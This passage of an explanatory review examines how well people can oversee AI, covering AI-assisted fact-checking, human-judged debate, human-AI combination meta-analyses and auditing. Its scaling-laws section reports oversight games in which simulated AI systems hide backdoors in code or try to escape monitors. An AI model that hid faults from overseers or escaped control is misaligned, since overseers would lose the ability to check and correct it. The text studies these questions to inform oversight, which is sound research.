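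They then tried nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence made them less accurate on the sentences the AI had misjudged. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, without lowering it where the AI was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

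In a later round, the participants had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and the full display of the assistant's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

### Evaluators who hear both sides

Debate is another way to help an evaluator. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, which gives each a reason to point out the other's errors, and a person judges who is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people in five experiments about little-known science and technology. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

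Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, did not help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The best method combined several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low, since guessing between the two possible answers gives 50%. With about 100 people per experiment, the margin of error is around 10 points, so the individual judges may have ended up no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support this increase. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, a one-round debate did not help people.

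Debate seems most useful for correcting people who start out wrong. This doesn't show that people could supervise a much more capable system, especially since a large skill gap between the evaluator and the debaters may matter more on harder questions.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chance of success changes with the gap in ability between it and the system it oversees. They used AI systems on both sides because it is easy to find AI overseers of many strengths. Their model of skill is close to the idea of diminishing returns. Below some level of general ability, a system can't do the task at all. Above that level, its skill at the task rises steadily with general ability until it has mastered the task, after which more ability brings no improvement.

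They first checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it. The programs' skill followed the expected pattern and stopped improving once the models had found the perfect strategy.

The game also shows that a ceiling on skill does not make a contest fair. The player who starts can win every time, even against a perfect opponent, by saying 1 and then always bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. Similarly, if people and an AI system were both at the ceiling of some oversight task, the people overseeing it could still lose nearly every time because the task favored the AI.

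Engels and colleagues then studied four games that resemble oversight. The overseers could work in stages, with a trusted system checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. The researchers rated the AI systems' general ability on an Elo scale and calculated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer. In chess, a player 400 points weaker than their opponent has an expected score of about 9%.

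| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Adding stages makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed. If three checks each work 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time. The rates in the table are for the best number of stages, and they fall further for stronger systems.

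The four games also responded differently to greater ability. In the main debate experiment, more capable judges performed better but more capable debaters did not, which is what a designer of an oversight method would want. In the code game, greater capability helped attackers more than defenders. Looking only at these trends can be misleading. In Wargames, stronger AI systems were no better at escaping and stronger monitors were better at stopping them, but the overseers still failed more than 90% of the time because the simulation favored the escaping side from the start.

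These percentages are not forecasts for human overseers, because the systems were acting out roles, the hidden faults were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, and the ratings of general ability came from chatbot users' preferences. But the variation among tasks probably carries over. At the same gap in general ability, the overseer's chance of success was five times higher in one game than in another.

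### Whether human judgment improves the result

If people could tell which of a system's answers were wrong, letting them overrule it should improve the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the setups, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

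Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference. In recognizing birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

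Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and got a similar result. Human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures are less certain than their precision suggests.

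Both analyses use a demanding standard, because nobody knows in advance which side will be better. When the two are about equally good, part of the winner's lead in a small experiment is also luck. But luck can hardly explain the large losses where the AI was clearly ahead.

The effect also appears in a forecasting task close to what company boards and investors do. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper from the University of Michigan and two other universities, compared people's and AI models' predictions of which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Everyone read the same 500-word summaries while fundraising was still open, so nobody could look up the result. The human forecasters were 346 managers, who compared projects in pairs, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30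 on camera without using any technology.

Csaszar and colleagues measured how well each ranking correlated with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. The best investor scored 0.45, another scored 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking scored 0.19. Averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, lower than the model's score alone.

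With only 30 projects, this is suggestive rather than conclusive. The best model's lead over the best investor narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.063). The researchers combined the rankings afterward, so nobody worked together, and an investor who could question the model might have added more. The managers also did much better on another measure. Their five favorites raised 85% as much as the five most successful projects, compared with 50% for the best investor's favorites. But one project raised over a third of all the money, so this measure depends on very few picks.

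A more interesting weakness is that Csaszar and colleagues identified Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model only after the results were in. The 19 models in their statistical comparison averaged 0.51, only slightly above the best investor, and some models that lead on other tests came near the bottom. An investor who wanted to delegate the decision would first have had to pick the right model, and 30 projects are too few to tell reliably which models are good. So even if people add nothing to a forecast, they may still have to decide whose forecast to use.

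Csaszar and colleagues think it helps oversight that the models write out their reasoning, which a company can inspect and debate. The experiments on evaluators make this less reassuring, because people who only read a persuasive argument for a wrong answer often accept it. Written reasons are useful if someone can check them against something else.

Feedback may help people evaluate AI advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis and found more promising results where people learned how their decisions had turned out and the AI explained its advice. This fits the contrast between weather and strategy, because daily results can teach a forecaster when to overrule a model, which a board cannot learn from one result in ten years. If so, people will be worst at judging an AI's reasons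 in fields where outcomes are too rare to judge it by.

### Goals, values and audits

The main reply is that oversight differs from prediction, and a person who cannot improve a forecast can still decide what to use it for. Jain and colleagues argue that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences, and that developers will have to keep asking people what they value because those values keep changing.

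Authority over goals protects people only if they can also detect serious errors in the predictions they rely on. Suppose a city has to choose between a cheap flood barrier and an expensive one. Forecasting skill can't settle how much money the residents should give up for greater safety, but they need a forecast to apply their values to the choice. If an AI system predicts that the cheap barrier will fail once in a hundred years and the true figure is once in twenty, the residents may choose a barrier they would never have accepted had they known the risk.

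A small gap does help with that, because a team of human forecasters nearly as accurate as the system can make its own forecast and compare. Forecasts of one failure in 90 years and one in 100 would be too close to matter, but forecasts of one in 20 and one in 100 would be a reason to stop and investigate. This comparison is the best defense of step 4 because it can check a single decision without thousands of outcomes. However, the experiments with AI assistance suggest that the team needs to reach its own view before seeing the system's answer, and the check fails if both rely on the same mistaken data.

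Auditors have a further advantage because they can learn that a system makes errors without catching all of them. Suppose 5% of a system's reports contain a serious flaw, and an auditor recognizes 36.7% of the flawed reports, the rate at which unaided people correctly answered questions that Sonnet got wrong. If she examines 100 reports, she has an 84% chance of finding at least one flaw. If she recognizes only 20.6%, the rate for people after they saw the AI's suggestions, the chance is still 64%.

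The auditor would have difficulty knowing which of her findings are real. The same people gave a wrong answer on about 24% of the items that Sonnet got right. An auditor with that record would raise about 23 false alarms and about two real ones in 100 reports. To separate them, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on her own judgment or the system's, such as a bank record, a laboratory test or a calculation she can repeat. She can find such evidence for a claim about last year's accounts, but not for a claim that a strategy will succeed in ten years.
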